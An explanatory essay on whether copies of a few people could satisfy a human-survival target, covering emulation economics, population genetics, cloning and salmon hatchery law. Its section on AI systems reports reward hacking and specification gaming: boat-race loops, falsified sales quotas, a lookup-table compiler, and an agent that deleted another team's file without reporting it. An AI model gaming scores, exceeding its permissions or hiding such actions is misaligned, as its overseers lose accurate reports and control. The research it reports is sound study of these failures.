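In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes a world that fills with copies even though nobody has set a survival target. He assumes that engineers learn to emulate brains before they can build human-level AI by other means, and applies ordinary economics to the result.

An employer who needs a thousand good lawyers could train one emulated lawyer and copy her a thousand times. Training is a one-off cost, like F, and the hardware for each copy is a running cost, like c. As long as a copy earns more than she costs to run, making another is profitable, so the number of emulations grows and wages fall towards the cost of running one. Employers want the most productive workers, and they can all hire copies of the same person. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of a few hundred people.

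This forecast depends on its starting assumption, and no human emulations exist to test it on. But it weakens the hope that competition would preserve variety where a single all-powerful AI would not. Even if everyone in Hanson's world preferred a varied population, each employer would still gain by hiring another copy of the best lawyer and would gain little by paying extra for someone different.

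The few hundred originals are also there because an economy needs people who are good at different jobs, and the best lawyer may be a poor engineer. An optimizer that only has to keep a certain number of people alive has no jobs to fill, so it could manage with fewer originals.

### What AI systems do with stated goals

Nobody has given an AI a human survival target and the power to rearrange humanity to meet it, but researchers have measured specification gaming in ordinary tasks. They often call it reward hacking when the stated goal is a score or reward.

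The case most like a headcount comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI trained a program to maximise the score, and reported in 2016 that the boat had stopped following the course and was going in circles, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. The designers had taken a high score as a sign of progress along the track, but repetition raised the score without any progress, much as copying people raises a headcount without adding anyone different.

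That program found its trick by trial and error. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a post about more recent models, argues that they often work out how they will be scored and then pursue the score on purpose.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on a simplified boat race, one of a set of small text-based worlds. The agent moves around a grid and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden score measures whether it is doing what the designers wanted. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow, and continued after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. When the researchers trained smaller models on the visible reward, these also ended up going back and forth. In the larger of these, the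 visible reward rose to about 22, while the hidden score ended near zero out of a possible 50 or so.

The loop also earned less of the visible reward than driving laps did. GPT-5-mini averaged about 9 points from the loop, while the model that drove laps averaged 24. The trained models had settled on the first behavior that earned points and never found the better one. This is some evidence against the fourth premise as a description of current systems, since they do not reliably find the highest-scoring option. It is not reassuring about satisficing, though, because the first adequate option these models found was the perverse loop.

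The prompts in this experiment did not tell the models what the task was for. When Çağatan and Zhao told a weaker Qwen model to complete laps, its average hidden score rose from −9 to 22, so a good part of its failure had come from what the instructions left out. The same would be true if an AI met a survival target with copies of a few people because the target did not mention variety.

Other tests use tasks closer to office work. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers or users would not want. In one, the model has to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, but there are too few valid ones to meet its quota. It can reach the quota by logging a colleague's sale as its own or by confirming a sale with too large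 a discount. Every leading model tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the Claude models least often.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewards successful reasoning, mostly on problems such as mathematics and code. The training raised the rate of gaming by between 32% and 170%. The increase averaged 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others. Telling the models not to use a particular exploit nearly eliminated gaming in the sales task but worked less well in the coding tasks. The researchers point out that a developer outside the laboratory would seldom know every exploit in advance.

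The sales quota and a headcount are both numbers to be reached, but an invalid sale breaks a rule the model has been given. If copies really are people, an AI that uses them to meet a headcount target has recorded nothing false, so a ban on false entries would not stop it.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report a clearer example of an optimizer rejecting the real thing. They set coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that used the features together. One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. An agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a program that only looked up stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure ranked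 programs by their visible results, so it selected the lookup program over the genuine compiler.

Existing humanity could be in the same position as that first compiler. It is already there and is what the designers wanted, but a search that ranks options by other criteria would give neither fact any weight.

Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare in *SpecBench*. Far more often, agents wrote features that worked alone but failed when combined, which looks more like poor engineering than trickery. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden results. But the gaps tended to grow with task size, and in the worst tenth of runs they widened by about 27 percentage points or more for each tenfold increase in program length.

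The newest figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the rates: 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

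The low rates show that developers can make models that seldom cheat in tests like these, but Gray Swan still wants the rates lower. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day, so a small rate adds up. At 0.8%, an agent with a thousand opportunities would cheat about eight times.

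These percentages depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on that benchmark at 11%, nearly three times its rate in Gray Swan's test, and the next lowest rate was 39%. Rogero also finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models game more often. None of these rates is an estimate of the chance that a far more powerful AI would exploit a survival target.

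These tasks also differ from the scenario because the models cheated on tests, quotas and storage limits, and none had to kill anyone to get a better score. Developers train models to refuse to hurt people, and that training might stop an AI from replacing humanity with copies even if it cheats freely at programming. The same training would be less likely to prevent restoration, which need not harm anyone.

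## How much genetic variety would a few copied people carry?

If an AI filled the world with clones or full duplicates of five people, most of the genetic differences among the other 8 billion would disappear. (Emulations have no genes.) How much would disappear depends on which differences one measures.

People can carry different versions of the DNA at a particular place, or locus. These versions are called alleles. For example, A, B and O are alleles of one blood group gene. A person has two alleles at nearly every locus, one from each parent. Five people therefore have at most ten different alleles at a locus, and a billion clones of each person would add only the occasional new mutation.

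One way to measure variety is to count the alleles at a locus. Another is heterozygosity, the chance that two alleles drawn at random from the population are different. Heterozygosity is zero if everyone has the same allele and 50% if the population has two equally common alleles.

### What the founders keep

A founder is an individual from whom a later population descends. Suppose N unrelated founders are picked at random, so that they have 2N alleles at each locus. Draw one of these alleles, put it back and draw again. The chance of drawing the same one twice is 1/(2N), and in that case there is no difference to find. Otherwise the two alleles came separately from the old population and are as likely to differ as any other two. On average, then:

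share of heterozygosity kept = 1 − 1/(2N)

For five founders this is 1 − 1/10, or 90%.

The sum for a single allele is different. If an allele makes up a fraction p of all those in the population, one draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and the founders lack it only if all 2N draws miss:

chance of missing the allele = (1 − p)^(2N)

For an allele with a frequency of 1% and five founders, this is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 90%.

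| Founders | Heterozygosity kept | Chance of missing a 10% allele | Chance of missing a 1% allele | Chance of missing a 0.1% allele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 81% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 90% | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 99% | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 99.9% | practically zero | under 0.01% | 37% |

Five people keep nearly all the heterozygosity but lose nearly all the rare alleles. Even an allele with a frequency of 1%, which about 160 million people alive today carry, would probably be missing from five random founders.

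The two measures give different results because heterozygosity depends mostly on common alleles. For example, if a gene has two alleles with frequencies of 45% each and ten with frequencies of 1% each, two alleles drawn at random differ about 59% of the time. If all ten rare alleles disappear and the other two become equally common, two random draws still differ 50% of the time. The population has lost ten of its twelve alleles but only about a sixth of its heterozygosity.

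Real genes can be more varied than this. *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* (Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman, 2024) cites a survey of 50 breeding pairs of Magellanic penguins that found 45 alleles of a single immune gene. Two penguins would keep 75% of the heterozygosity on average, but could carry at most four of the 45 alleles. Five could carry at most ten. *Maintenance of Genetic Diversity in an Introduced Island Population of Guanacos* reports a simulation in which cutting a population of 10,000 guanacos, wild relatives of the llama, to 15 removed about 29% of the alleles but only 3.5% of the heterozygosity.

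Allendorf and colleagues use the example of captive birds that must fly further after release to show what each measure is good for. If two common alleles give an endurance of 1 and 1.1 units, natural selection can start favouring the better one at once. A rare third allele worth 1.2 units hardly affects the first few generations, but a population without it will never fly as far as one that has it. *Ne Does Not Provide Sufficient Information on Allelic Variation*, a comment on their paper, describes this as the difference between adapting quickly and adapting well. Descendants of five people could probably still adapt at close to the usual speed, but they would lack most of the rare alleles that might help in new conditions.

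### Later generations

A bottleneck is a sharp fall in the number of individuals who pass on genes. If the population stays small afterwards, it goes on losing variation by chance, because some people have no children and each parent passes on only one of two alleles at a locus. Biologists call this genetic drift. After t generations:

share of heterozygosity kept = (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

Ne is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one. It is usually well below the census size, the plain number of individuals. One reason is an uneven balance of the sexes, for which the usual approximation is:

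Ne ≈ (4 × females × males) / (females + males)

A village of 99 women and one man has an effective population size (Ne) of about 4, the same as two women and two men, because half of every child's genes come from the one father.

The amount of variety that survives therefore depends heavily on how fast the population recovers. If Ne stays at five for ten generations, only 35% of the original heterozygosity is left, but if numbers grow quickly after the first generation, the population keeps most of the 90% it still had at that point.

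A population can have a low Ne and still keep most of its alleles. Allendorf and colleagues imagine a forest of 500 pines in which loggers leave one tree standing, with 5,000 seeds already fertilised by pollen from the whole forest. Because the seeds share one mother, Ne falls to about 4 and the next generation loses 12.5% of its heterozygosity. But the pollen came from 500 trees, so the seeds still carry almost every allele. A few surviving women with a large sperm bank would be in a similar position.

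### How copying differs from a bottleneck

After an ordinary bottleneck, the survivors have children, and each child gets a new mixture of their genes. A parent passes on one chromosome from each of 23 pairs, so a couple can produce about 70 trillion combinations, even ignoring the exchange of DNA between paired chromosomes. If one couple could have 1.6 billion children, almost all of them would be genetically distinct, whereas 1.6 billion clones of one woman would all have the same genotype (a person's full set of alleles).

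Natural selection can favour a useful combination of genes only if that combination arises. At a locus where the five founders have ten different alleles, generations of breeding could produce 55 different pairs, while copying would preserve the founders' five. If all new people were copies, selection could act only on the five founders' genotypes and any new mutations.

Copying has one genetic advantage over breeding from a few survivors. If the optimizer keeps making all five kinds of people in equal numbers, there is no genetic drift, and the population can stay at 90% indefinitely. But the optimizer could lose one of the five founders through a single decision, for instance if it stopped copying a man because he eats more than the others.

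Clones are also no more inbred than their originals. A clone has the same heterozygosity as the woman she was copied from, even if every other person on Earth is a clone of the same woman. The 50% figure for one founder describes the pool of alleles, and it would apply to individuals only if the clones had children with each other.

Copies of one person couldn't have children together unaided, because they are all the same sex. If a laboratory learned to make sperm from a woman's cells, two of her clones could have a child, who would be as inbred as the offspring of a plant that fertilises itself. Geneticists measure inbreeding with the inbreeding coefficient, the chance that a child's two alleles at a locus both descend from the same allele in a shared ancestor. *Computing the Minimal Crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) gives it as 50% for self-fertilisation, 25% for the child of a brother and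 sister, and 6.25% for the child of first cousins.

Many damaging alleles have little effect on someone who also carries a working version. Inbreeding does harm because children of relatives are more likely to inherit two damaging versions of the same gene. Marin (2017) writes in *HERITAGE* that ill effects begin to show at inbreeding coefficients above 5%, with a significant loss of vitality above 10%.

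A world with copies of both sexes would reach that level soon after people started having children. Suppose the five originals are three women and two men, all unrelated. The first children of their clones would not be inbred, but two of those children would be full siblings genetically if their mothers were clones of the same woman and their fathers were clones of the same man. If that generation chose partners at random, a sixth of the couples would be genetic full siblings and half would be half-siblings. Their children would have an average inbreeding coefficient of about 10.4%, even in a population of billions. Matching people who shared no parental genotype would postpone the problem by only one generation, because everyone after that would descend from both men.

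### Disease in a uniform population

Growers propagate bananas from offshoots, so the plants of one variety are clones. Gros Michel was the main export banana until the mid-twentieth century, when Panama disease, caused by a soil fungus, ruined plantations across Latin America. Exporters switched to Cavendish, which resisted that strain of the fungus. Cavendish plants are also clones, and a newer strain now kills them.

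Populating the world with copies of a few people need not raise the average number of victims of a disease, but it creates a real risk of losing everyone. Suppose that a new virus is deadly to one genotype in ten (an invented figure). Among 8 billion different people, about 800 million are vulnerable. If everyone is a copy of one randomly chosen person, there is a 90% chance that nobody is vulnerable and a 10% chance that everybody is. With five originals copied in equal numbers, there is a 41% chance that at least 1.6 billion people are vulnerable and a one in 100,000 chance that all 8 billion are. The expected number of vulnerable people is 800 million in all three cases.

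This calculation probably understates the danger, because viruses evolve. In the five-person world, a virus that became better at infecting one genotype would have adapted to a fifth of humanity. Immune genes tend to have many alleles, so they lose a large share of their variety in a bottleneck. Allendorf and colleagues describe research finding that small, isolated populations of tropical trees had fewer kinds of disease-resistance gene and weaker defences against their own species' pathogens.

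People have defences that bananas lack, including vaccines, quarantine and immune systems that learn from infection. Even identical twins do not always catch the same illnesses. The banana's history shows that one disease can ruin a clonal population, but not how likely that would be with people.

### Species that came back from a few survivors

By 1892, hunters had reduced the northern elephant seal to about 20 animals. There are now more than 220,000, so by headcount the species has recovered. *Genomics of post-bottleneck recovery in the northern elephant seal* (Hoelzel, Gkafas and colleagues, 2024) compared seal genomes from before the bottleneck with modern ones. Average heterozygosity had fallen from 0.00142 to 0.000176, a loss of about 88%.

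Twenty founders should keep 97.5% of heterozygosity in the first generation. The seals probably did much worse because a few males father most of the pups and numbers stayed low for some time. Hoffman, Vendrami and colleagues (2024), in *Genomic and fitness consequences of a near-extinction event*, estimated an effective population size (Ne) of 6 during a bottleneck that lasted six generations. That would still leave about 59% of heterozygosity under the formula, so it does not explain the whole fall. The comparison is rough, since the older average comes from only five genomes, which varied widely.

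The two teams disagreed about whether the seals are worse off. Hoelzel and colleagues found that more inbred females weaned fewer pups a year, although inbreeding explained only about 14% of the variation in that rate among the 40 females they studied. One dominant male made over 90% of the matings observed in his harem but fathered under a quarter of the pups tested. Both his alleles were broken at four of five genes linked to male fertility, compared with only one or two of those genes in three other dominant males.

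Hoffman and colleagues examined 219 young seals that had died after stranding and found no link between inbreeding and body weight, blubber or disease. They suggest that the bottleneck removed many harmful alleles, because animals that inherited two copies of such an allele tended to die or fail to breed. Breeding success depends on many genes, so some alleles that reduce it could remain even after selection had removed most of those that made seals prone to disease.

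This clearing-out carried a high risk of extinction. In the computer simulations that best matched the seals' history, the species died out in 41% of runs under one assumption about its numbers and 98% under another. Without harmful mutations, it never died out. An optimizer that copied people would avoid this danger but also skip the clearing-out, so the copies would still carry the originals' hidden harmful alleles if they later began having children.

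The colonial tuco-tuco, a burrowing rodent in Patagonia, is better evidence that a species can live with little genetic variety. In *Bayesian Estimation of the Timing and Severity of a Population Bottleneck*, Chan, Anderson and Hadly (2006) used DNA from ancient remains in two caves to estimate that the effective number of females fell by 99.7%, from about 95,000 to fewer than 300, nearly 3,000 years ago. The species has probably lived with very little genetic variation for more than 2,000 years.

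That counts against any claim that a uniform population must soon die out. But 300 females are far more than five founders, and the estimate is based on DNA inherited only from mothers. The tuco-tuco and the elephant seal also both survived. Species that vanished after similar bottlenecks are much harder to study, so the known cases probably make bottlenecks look safer than they are.

Until cloning added another, all the black-footed ferrets in the American breeding programme descended from seven founders. Breeding alone added no founders, although *Evolving conservation* (vonHoldt, James and colleagues, 2026), a review with some authors from the biotechnology company Colossal Biosciences, reports that those seven led to the birth of more than 11,000 kits.

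Biologists had frozen cells from Willa, a female ferret who died in 1988 and left no living descendants. Smithsonian Magazine reports that her cells contain three times as much genetic diversity as living ferrets. The programme has produced three clones from the cells, and one, Antonia, gave birth in 2024. Revive & Restore's *Five Years Later*, an account by one of the organisations behind the cloning, says that 15 ferrets in the breeding population now carry Willa's genes.

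The three clones add three ferrets to the population but only one founder, the eighth, and more clones of Willa would not add another. The clones helped because Willa's line was missing from the population and because they could breed with males from the other lines. An optimizer that copied five people and let everyone else die out would be using the same technique, but it would reduce genetic variety instead of increasing it.

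### How many founders would people need?

In 1980, Ian Franklin and Michael Soulé proposed a conservation rule of thumb that a population needs an effective size (Ne) of at least 50 to limit inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough variation for long-term evolution. A population loses 1% of its heterozygosity per generation at an Ne of 50, and 0.1% at 500.

Both numbers are effective sizes (Ne), so the headcount has to be larger. Hoelzel and colleagues cite a review of wildlife in which Ne is about a tenth of the census size. At that ratio, an Ne of 500 requires 5,000 individuals, which is also the forecasting tournament's threshold for extinction. Allendorf and colleagues cite a review of more than 200 species with an average ratio of about 0.35, which would lower the requirement to about 1,400. So a population of 5,000 ordinary survivors might well have enough genetic variety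 to last, but one made up of copies of five people would have only the variety of those five.

The most detailed estimates for humans come from people planning hypothetical voyages to other stars, in which a closed crew would have to reproduce for centuries. Marin reports that the anthropologist John Moore thought 150 to 180 people would be enough for 200 years. In 2014, Cameron Smith estimated that a voyage of only five generations would need 14,000 to 44,000 people to keep a large gene pool and allow for one disaster.

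Marin and Beluffi got a far smaller number for a much longer trip. They simulated a 6,300-year journey to Proxima Centauri b, the nearest known planet outside the solar system, 100 times for each crew size. Every run succeeded with a starting crew of 98, about half succeeded with 50, and none succeeded with fewer than 28.

Marin and Beluffi's figure of 98 people depends on strict conditions. The first crew are all unrelated, half women and half men. Couples may have children only between the ages of 32 and 40, and a yearly check stops new pregnancies when the ship is nearly full. Relatives may not have children together, so a small crew can fail by running out of permitted partners. One disaster kills 30% of the crew, but only after 2,500 years, long after numbers have recovered. The model leaves out mutation, selection and genetic drift, and Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit.

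Over 6,300 years, the ban on inbreeding can prevent only fairly close relatives from having children together. Seven generations back, a person has 128 places in the family tree, and there are only 98 founders to fill them, so somewhere in that tree two people with a common ancestor must have had a child.

The estimates of 98 and 14,000 founders differ partly because they use different measures of variety. Ninety-eight founders keep 99.5% of heterozygosity, but they have a 14% chance of missing any given allele with a frequency of 1%, and an 82% chance of missing one with a frequency of 0.1%. Fourteen thousand founders would miss almost no alleles at either frequency. Five people fall short of all these estimates, although that does not prove their descendants would die out.

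### Did human ancestors pass through a bottleneck?

Human ancestors may have come close to extinction. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that human ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for 117,000 years.

Their method, FitCoal, searches for the population history that best fits a summary of how many genetic variants are rare and how many are common. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, argue that very different histories can produce nearly the same summary. They used another program, mushi, to design a history with only a mild decline that matched the summary almost as well. When they ran FitCoal on the summary from that history, it inferred a severe bottleneck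 that the history did not contain. They also found it odd that the bottleneck appeared in the original results for African populations but not for others, since these groups separated less than 100,000 years ago and should share the event. Cousins and Durvasula, in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that a model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than one without it.

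The original team defended its result in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The team compared FitCoal and mushi with ten billion simulations and found that FitCoal calculated the summary more accurately. FitCoal also detected a bottleneck that the team had built into simulated data, but mushi did not. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), the team now finds no significant difference between African and other populations, which would remove one objection. But a method that detects real bottlenecks may still report false ones, so the claim remains in doubt.

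Even if this bottleneck happened, it would be weak evidence about whether five people could restart humanity, because it involved more than 250 times as many founders, and they had children who mixed their genes. It would be better evidence of how a small population loses genetic variety over time. At an Ne of 1,280, drift removes only about 0.04% of heterozygosity per generation. Over 117,000 years, or roughly 4,900 generations, it would leave about 15% if no new mutations arose, far less than the 90% that five founders keep at the start.

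## What happened when conservation rules counted animals?

A salmon hatchery can stock a river with the offspring of a few parents, so the number of fish can rise while genetic variety falls. American officials, landowners and conservation groups spent most of the 2000s arguing in court about whether hatchery fish should count when the government decides which salmon are in danger of extinction.

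Hatchery workers catch adult salmon returning from the sea, fertilise the females' eggs with sperm from the males, and release the young after a period in captivity. Each young fish has a new mixture of its parents' genes, so it is not a copy. But a female lays thousands of eggs, and a hatchery can keep far more of the young alive than a river does, so a few pairs can supply a large part of the next generation.

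### Which salmon does the law protect?

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects species that are in danger of extinction ("endangered") or likely to become so ("threatened"). Its definition of a species includes any "distinct population segment" of a vertebrate, a phrase the act does not define. In 1991, the agency in charge of salmon decided that a group of salmon qualified if it bred largely apart from others and formed an important part of the species' evolutionary legacy. Officials would judge the second condition by asking whether losing the group would significantly reduce ecological and genetic diversity.

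The National Marine Fisheries Service (2005) later explained that it had at first looked only at whether naturally spawned fish could sustain themselves. A 1993 policy let hatchery fish belong to the same group as wild ones, but the agency would protect them only if the group needed them to recover, for instance because they carried much of its remaining genetic diversity. In August 1998 the agency listed coho salmon on the Oregon coast as threatened, but left out the group's nine hatchery populations.

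*Alsea Valley Alliance v. Evans and the Meaning of "Species"*, by Lewallen and Brooks, describes the origins of a lawsuit in which Brooks was one of the lawyers. State employees had clubbed hatchery coho to death with baseball bats, on the theory that these fish harmed the naturally spawning ones. A video of the killing reached local people who faced strict limits on using their land because coho were supposedly so scarce. They asked why the state was killing thousands of the fish, and sued as the Alsea Valley Alliance.

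In *Alsea Valley Alliance v. Evans* (2001), Judge Michael Hogan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon ruled for the challengers and set aside the coho salmon listing. According to a factsheet from NOAA Fisheries, the agency that had listed the fish, officials could decide which fish belonged to a group, but then had to list the whole group or none of it. The judge thought it arbitrary to protect only one of "two genetically identical coho salmon swimming side by side in the same stream". The agency also classed any fish born in a river as natural, even if its parents came from a hatchery. According to the law firm Sheppard Mullin, the offspring of hatchery and wild fish may have made up as much as 87% of the naturally spawning coho.

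Lewallen and Brooks expected that counting hatchery fish would take most salmon off the protected list. The agency did not appeal, but issued a new policy in 2005. Any listing of a group would include its hatchery fish, unless they had diverged too far genetically from the local wild ones, and officials would assess the group as a whole. But they would judge hatchery fish by "their contributions to conserving natural self-sustaining populations". A hatchery could improve a group's standing by restocking empty streams, or worsen it by reducing genetic diversity. Legal Planet's *Time for NMFS to lead on hatcheries* (2009) called this part of the policy vague and said it pleased no one.

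At the same time, the agency listed 16 groups of salmon, 15 of which it had already protected, so the new policy did not empty the list. But it allowed two levels of protection. Hatcheries may clip a small fin from their fish before release, and people may then catch those fish even if their group is threatened.

Both sides went back to court. The Alsea Valley Alliance objected that officials still assessed wild fish separately before considering the whole group. In August 2007, the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon held in *Alsea Valley Alliance v. Lautenbacher* that nothing in the Act forbids this. *Challenging the Government's Hatchery Listing Policy*, by Earthjustice, the legal group that represented the conservationists, says that under the ruling wild salmon "must" be counted separately, but the order only allows it.

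The other case concerned steelhead, close relatives of salmon, in the upper Columbia River. Dams built in the 1930s and 1940s had greatly reduced their numbers, and the agency listed them as endangered in 1997, partly because wild fish were so few compared with hatchery fish. In 2004 the agency added six hatchery stocks to the listed group. It then moved the group from "endangered" to the less serious "threatened", partly because of the hatchery fish now in the group. Conservation groups led by Trout Unlimited sued, and in June 2007 a federal court in Washington State agreed that the decision should depend on wild fish alone.

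The Ninth Circuit's *Trout Unlimited v. Lohn* (2009) reversed that ruling. The appeal judges agreed that the Act's main goal is to preserve natural populations that can survive in the wild. But they found that a large number of hatchery fish could not by itself improve a group's status, because officials had to consider the harm hatchery fish did as well as the help they gave. One expert panel had assessed the wild fish alone, and another report found that naturally produced steelhead had increased since 1997, at least partly because of hatcheries. The judges deferred to the agency on the science and ruled that its conclusion was reasonable, without deciding for themselves whether the steelhead were safer.

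### What each side thought the count was for

People who wanted officials to count hatchery fish argued from the Act's wording. Because it protects species and does not mention "natural populations", they said officials could not treat two fish differently after putting them in the same group. Pacific Legal Foundation, which brought the Alsea cases, complains in *Decision rendered in hatchery listing policy challenges* (2009) that even the 2005 policy systematically discounted hatchery fish. Lewallen and Brooks add that the smaller the category, the easier it is to call it threatened. They note that about 417,000 spring Chinook salmon returned to the Columbia River in 2001, against a previous record of 280,400, and question whether any truly wild salmon are left.

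Their opponents relied on the Act's purpose of conserving species together with the ecosystems they depend on. Trout Unlimited argued that hatchery fish can make a river look well stocked when its wild fish are dying out. Hatchery fish can also harm wild fish by competing with them, eating their young and spreading disease. In Earthjustice's *Judge Upholds Endangered Species Protections for Wild Salmon*, the scientist Jim Lichatowich says the aim should be wild stocks healthy enough that people no longer depend on hatcheries.

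The argument from wording has some force, since the agency itself had put the fish in one group. But one year's record run does not show how many fish there would be if the hatcheries closed, which is what matters if the aim is a population that can sustain itself.

### How extra fish can reduce genetic variety

The geneticists Nils Ryman and Linda Laikre described another danger in 1991. If a hatchery gives a few parents a very large number of surviving young, those parents' genes can crowd out everyone else's. The effective population size (Ne), which reflects how fast a population loses genetic variation, can then fall even though there are more fish. This is the Ryman–Laikre effect:

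1/Ne = x²/Nc + (1 − x)²/Nw

Here x is the share of the next generation that comes from the hatchery, Nc is the effective number of breeders in the hatchery, and Nw is the effective number in the wild.

The formula gives the chance that two gene copies picked at random from the next generation came from the same parent. The first term is the chance that both came from the hatchery, x², multiplied by the chance that two hatchery copies share a parent, 1/Nc. The second term is the same calculation for the wild fish. If one copy came from each place, they cannot share a parent, so the two terms add up to the overall chance. In an idealised population of size Ne, that chance is 1/Ne.

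Suppose a river has 500 effective breeders, and a hatchery with 10 adds enough young to make up half of the next generation:

1/Ne = 0.25/10 + 0.25/500 = 0.0255, so Ne ≈ 39

The river has twice as many young fish as it would have had without the hatchery, but the fish population's effective size has fallen from 500 to 39. The table shows how the result depends on the hatchery's share and on how many parents it uses.

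| Hatchery's share of the next generation | Ne with 10 hatchery breeders | Ne with 200 hatchery breeders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 |
| 2% | 510 | 520 |
| 10% | 382 | 599 |
| 50% | 39 | 571 |
| 90% | 12 | 246 |

A small contribution from a few extra parents raises Ne slightly, because it adds breeders without crowding out the rest. Rearranging the formula shows that a hatchery raises Ne when Nc/Nw exceeds x/(2 − x). To supply half of the next generation without lowering Ne, it therefore needs at least a third as many effective breeders as the river has.

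A single generation does modest damage. At an Ne of 39, a population loses about 1.3% of its heterozygosity, compared with 0.1% at 500. If the hatchery repeated this for ten generations, the loss would be about 12%, compared with 1%.

### What happened in real rivers

Van Doornik, Berejikian and Claiborne (2025), in *Genetic monitoring of a long-term, large-scale experimental steelhead supplementation program*, cite an example of the effect in which hatchery steelhead released into one river reduced the effective size of the whole population by nearly two-thirds. The programme that released them, like most, bred its fish artificially.

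Van Doornik and colleagues tested a method meant to avoid this. In three rivers that flow into Hood Canal, an inlet in Washington State, they let steelhead choose mates and lay eggs. They then took some of the eggs, usually aiming for 200 to 400 from each nest, and raised the young in captivity. This gave them offspring from more families than an ordinary hatchery has, with fewer from each family. They released most of the fish at two years old, ready to go to sea, and others as adults ready to breed. They released no fish into three similar rivers.

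Over 17 years, heterozygosity, the number of alleles and effective size did not change significantly in either set of rivers, even though the released fish bred. In the Dewatto River, fish released as adults accounted for more than half of the parentage of the young in three of the years tested.

The result is encouraging but not conclusive. Some yearly samples were small (one had only six fish), so the study could have missed a moderate change. Monitoring after the programme covered only three years, although Van Doornik and colleagues expected any harm to show up quickly. Trout of the same species that never go to sea also breed with the steelhead and may have kept the effective population size up.

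In an earlier trial of the method in another Hood Canal river, the average number of nests rose from 10 to 26 after the programme, and the effective number of breeders rose from 24.4 to 38.9 (Berejikian and Van Doornik, 2018, *Increased natural reproduction and genetic diversity one generation after cessation*). In four rivers without the programme, the number of nests stayed roughly level or fell. Because only one river was treated, a local cause is hard to rule out.

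Artificial breeding can also work if the breeders take enough care. *Multidisciplinary Evaluation of a 10-Year Restoration Program for Two Endangered Atlantic Salmon* (Fauchet, Ferchaud and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a programme for two salmon populations in Quebec's Romaine River and its tributary, the Puyjalon. The breeders kept the populations apart and used genetic tests to avoid pairing close relatives. They divided each female's eggs into three or four batches, fertilised each batch with sperm from a different male, and used each fish in at most four breeding years.

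Released fish came to make up around a quarter of the young in both populations. Under the formula, that share would reduce effective population size (Ne) only if the hatchery had less than a seventh as many effective breeders as the wild population. Fauchet and colleagues found no Ryman–Laikre effect, as the whole population consistently had a higher Ne than its wild part alone. The programme's main genetic loss came earlier, when many of the young fish caught for breeding never matured.

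These programmes kept or increased variety because their managers aimed to and accepted the extra work. A manager paid only for the number of fish released would have had little reason to sample dozens of nests or divide each female's eggs among several males.

### Why the Red List counts clones

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes the Red List, which classifies species by their risk of extinction. Several of its criteria depend on the number of "mature individuals", meaning those able to reproduce. Under its guidelines (IUCN, 2024), assessors should count reproducing units within a clone as individuals, unless the units cannot survive alone. A hundred plants that grew from the roots of one parent can therefore count as a hundred mature individuals.

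There is a good reason to count genetically identical plants separately, even though it looks like the loophole in a headcount survival criterion. The conservation criteria are meant to capture the danger that a small population will die out through chance deaths. Suppose each plant has a 10% chance of dying this year, independently of the others. The chance of losing all six plants in a population is then one in a million, whether or not they share the same genes. The reasoning is weaker for a disease that kills every plant with a certain genotype, because those deaths are not independent.

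King's lomatia, a shrub with red flowers, grows wild only in south-west Tasmania. The several hundred known plants all appear to be one clone. The species has three sets of chromosomes instead of the usual two and does not set seed, so it spreads by sending up new shoots. Having hundreds of stems protects the clone well against a falling tree, but perhaps very little against a new root disease. Fossil leaves that look the same are at least 43,600 years old, so the clone may have lasted that long. Like the tuco-tuco, it is evidence that a population with little genetic variety can survive, but both are known only because they survived.

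The guidelines don't make clear how many mature individuals this species has. The general rule accepts asexual reproduction, so every stem that could live alone would count. But the advice on trees excludes those that flower without producing viable seeds, and accepts vegetative clones only if they produce "viable offspring". The species therefore has hundreds of mature individuals if a new shoot counts as offspring, but none if only a seedling does.

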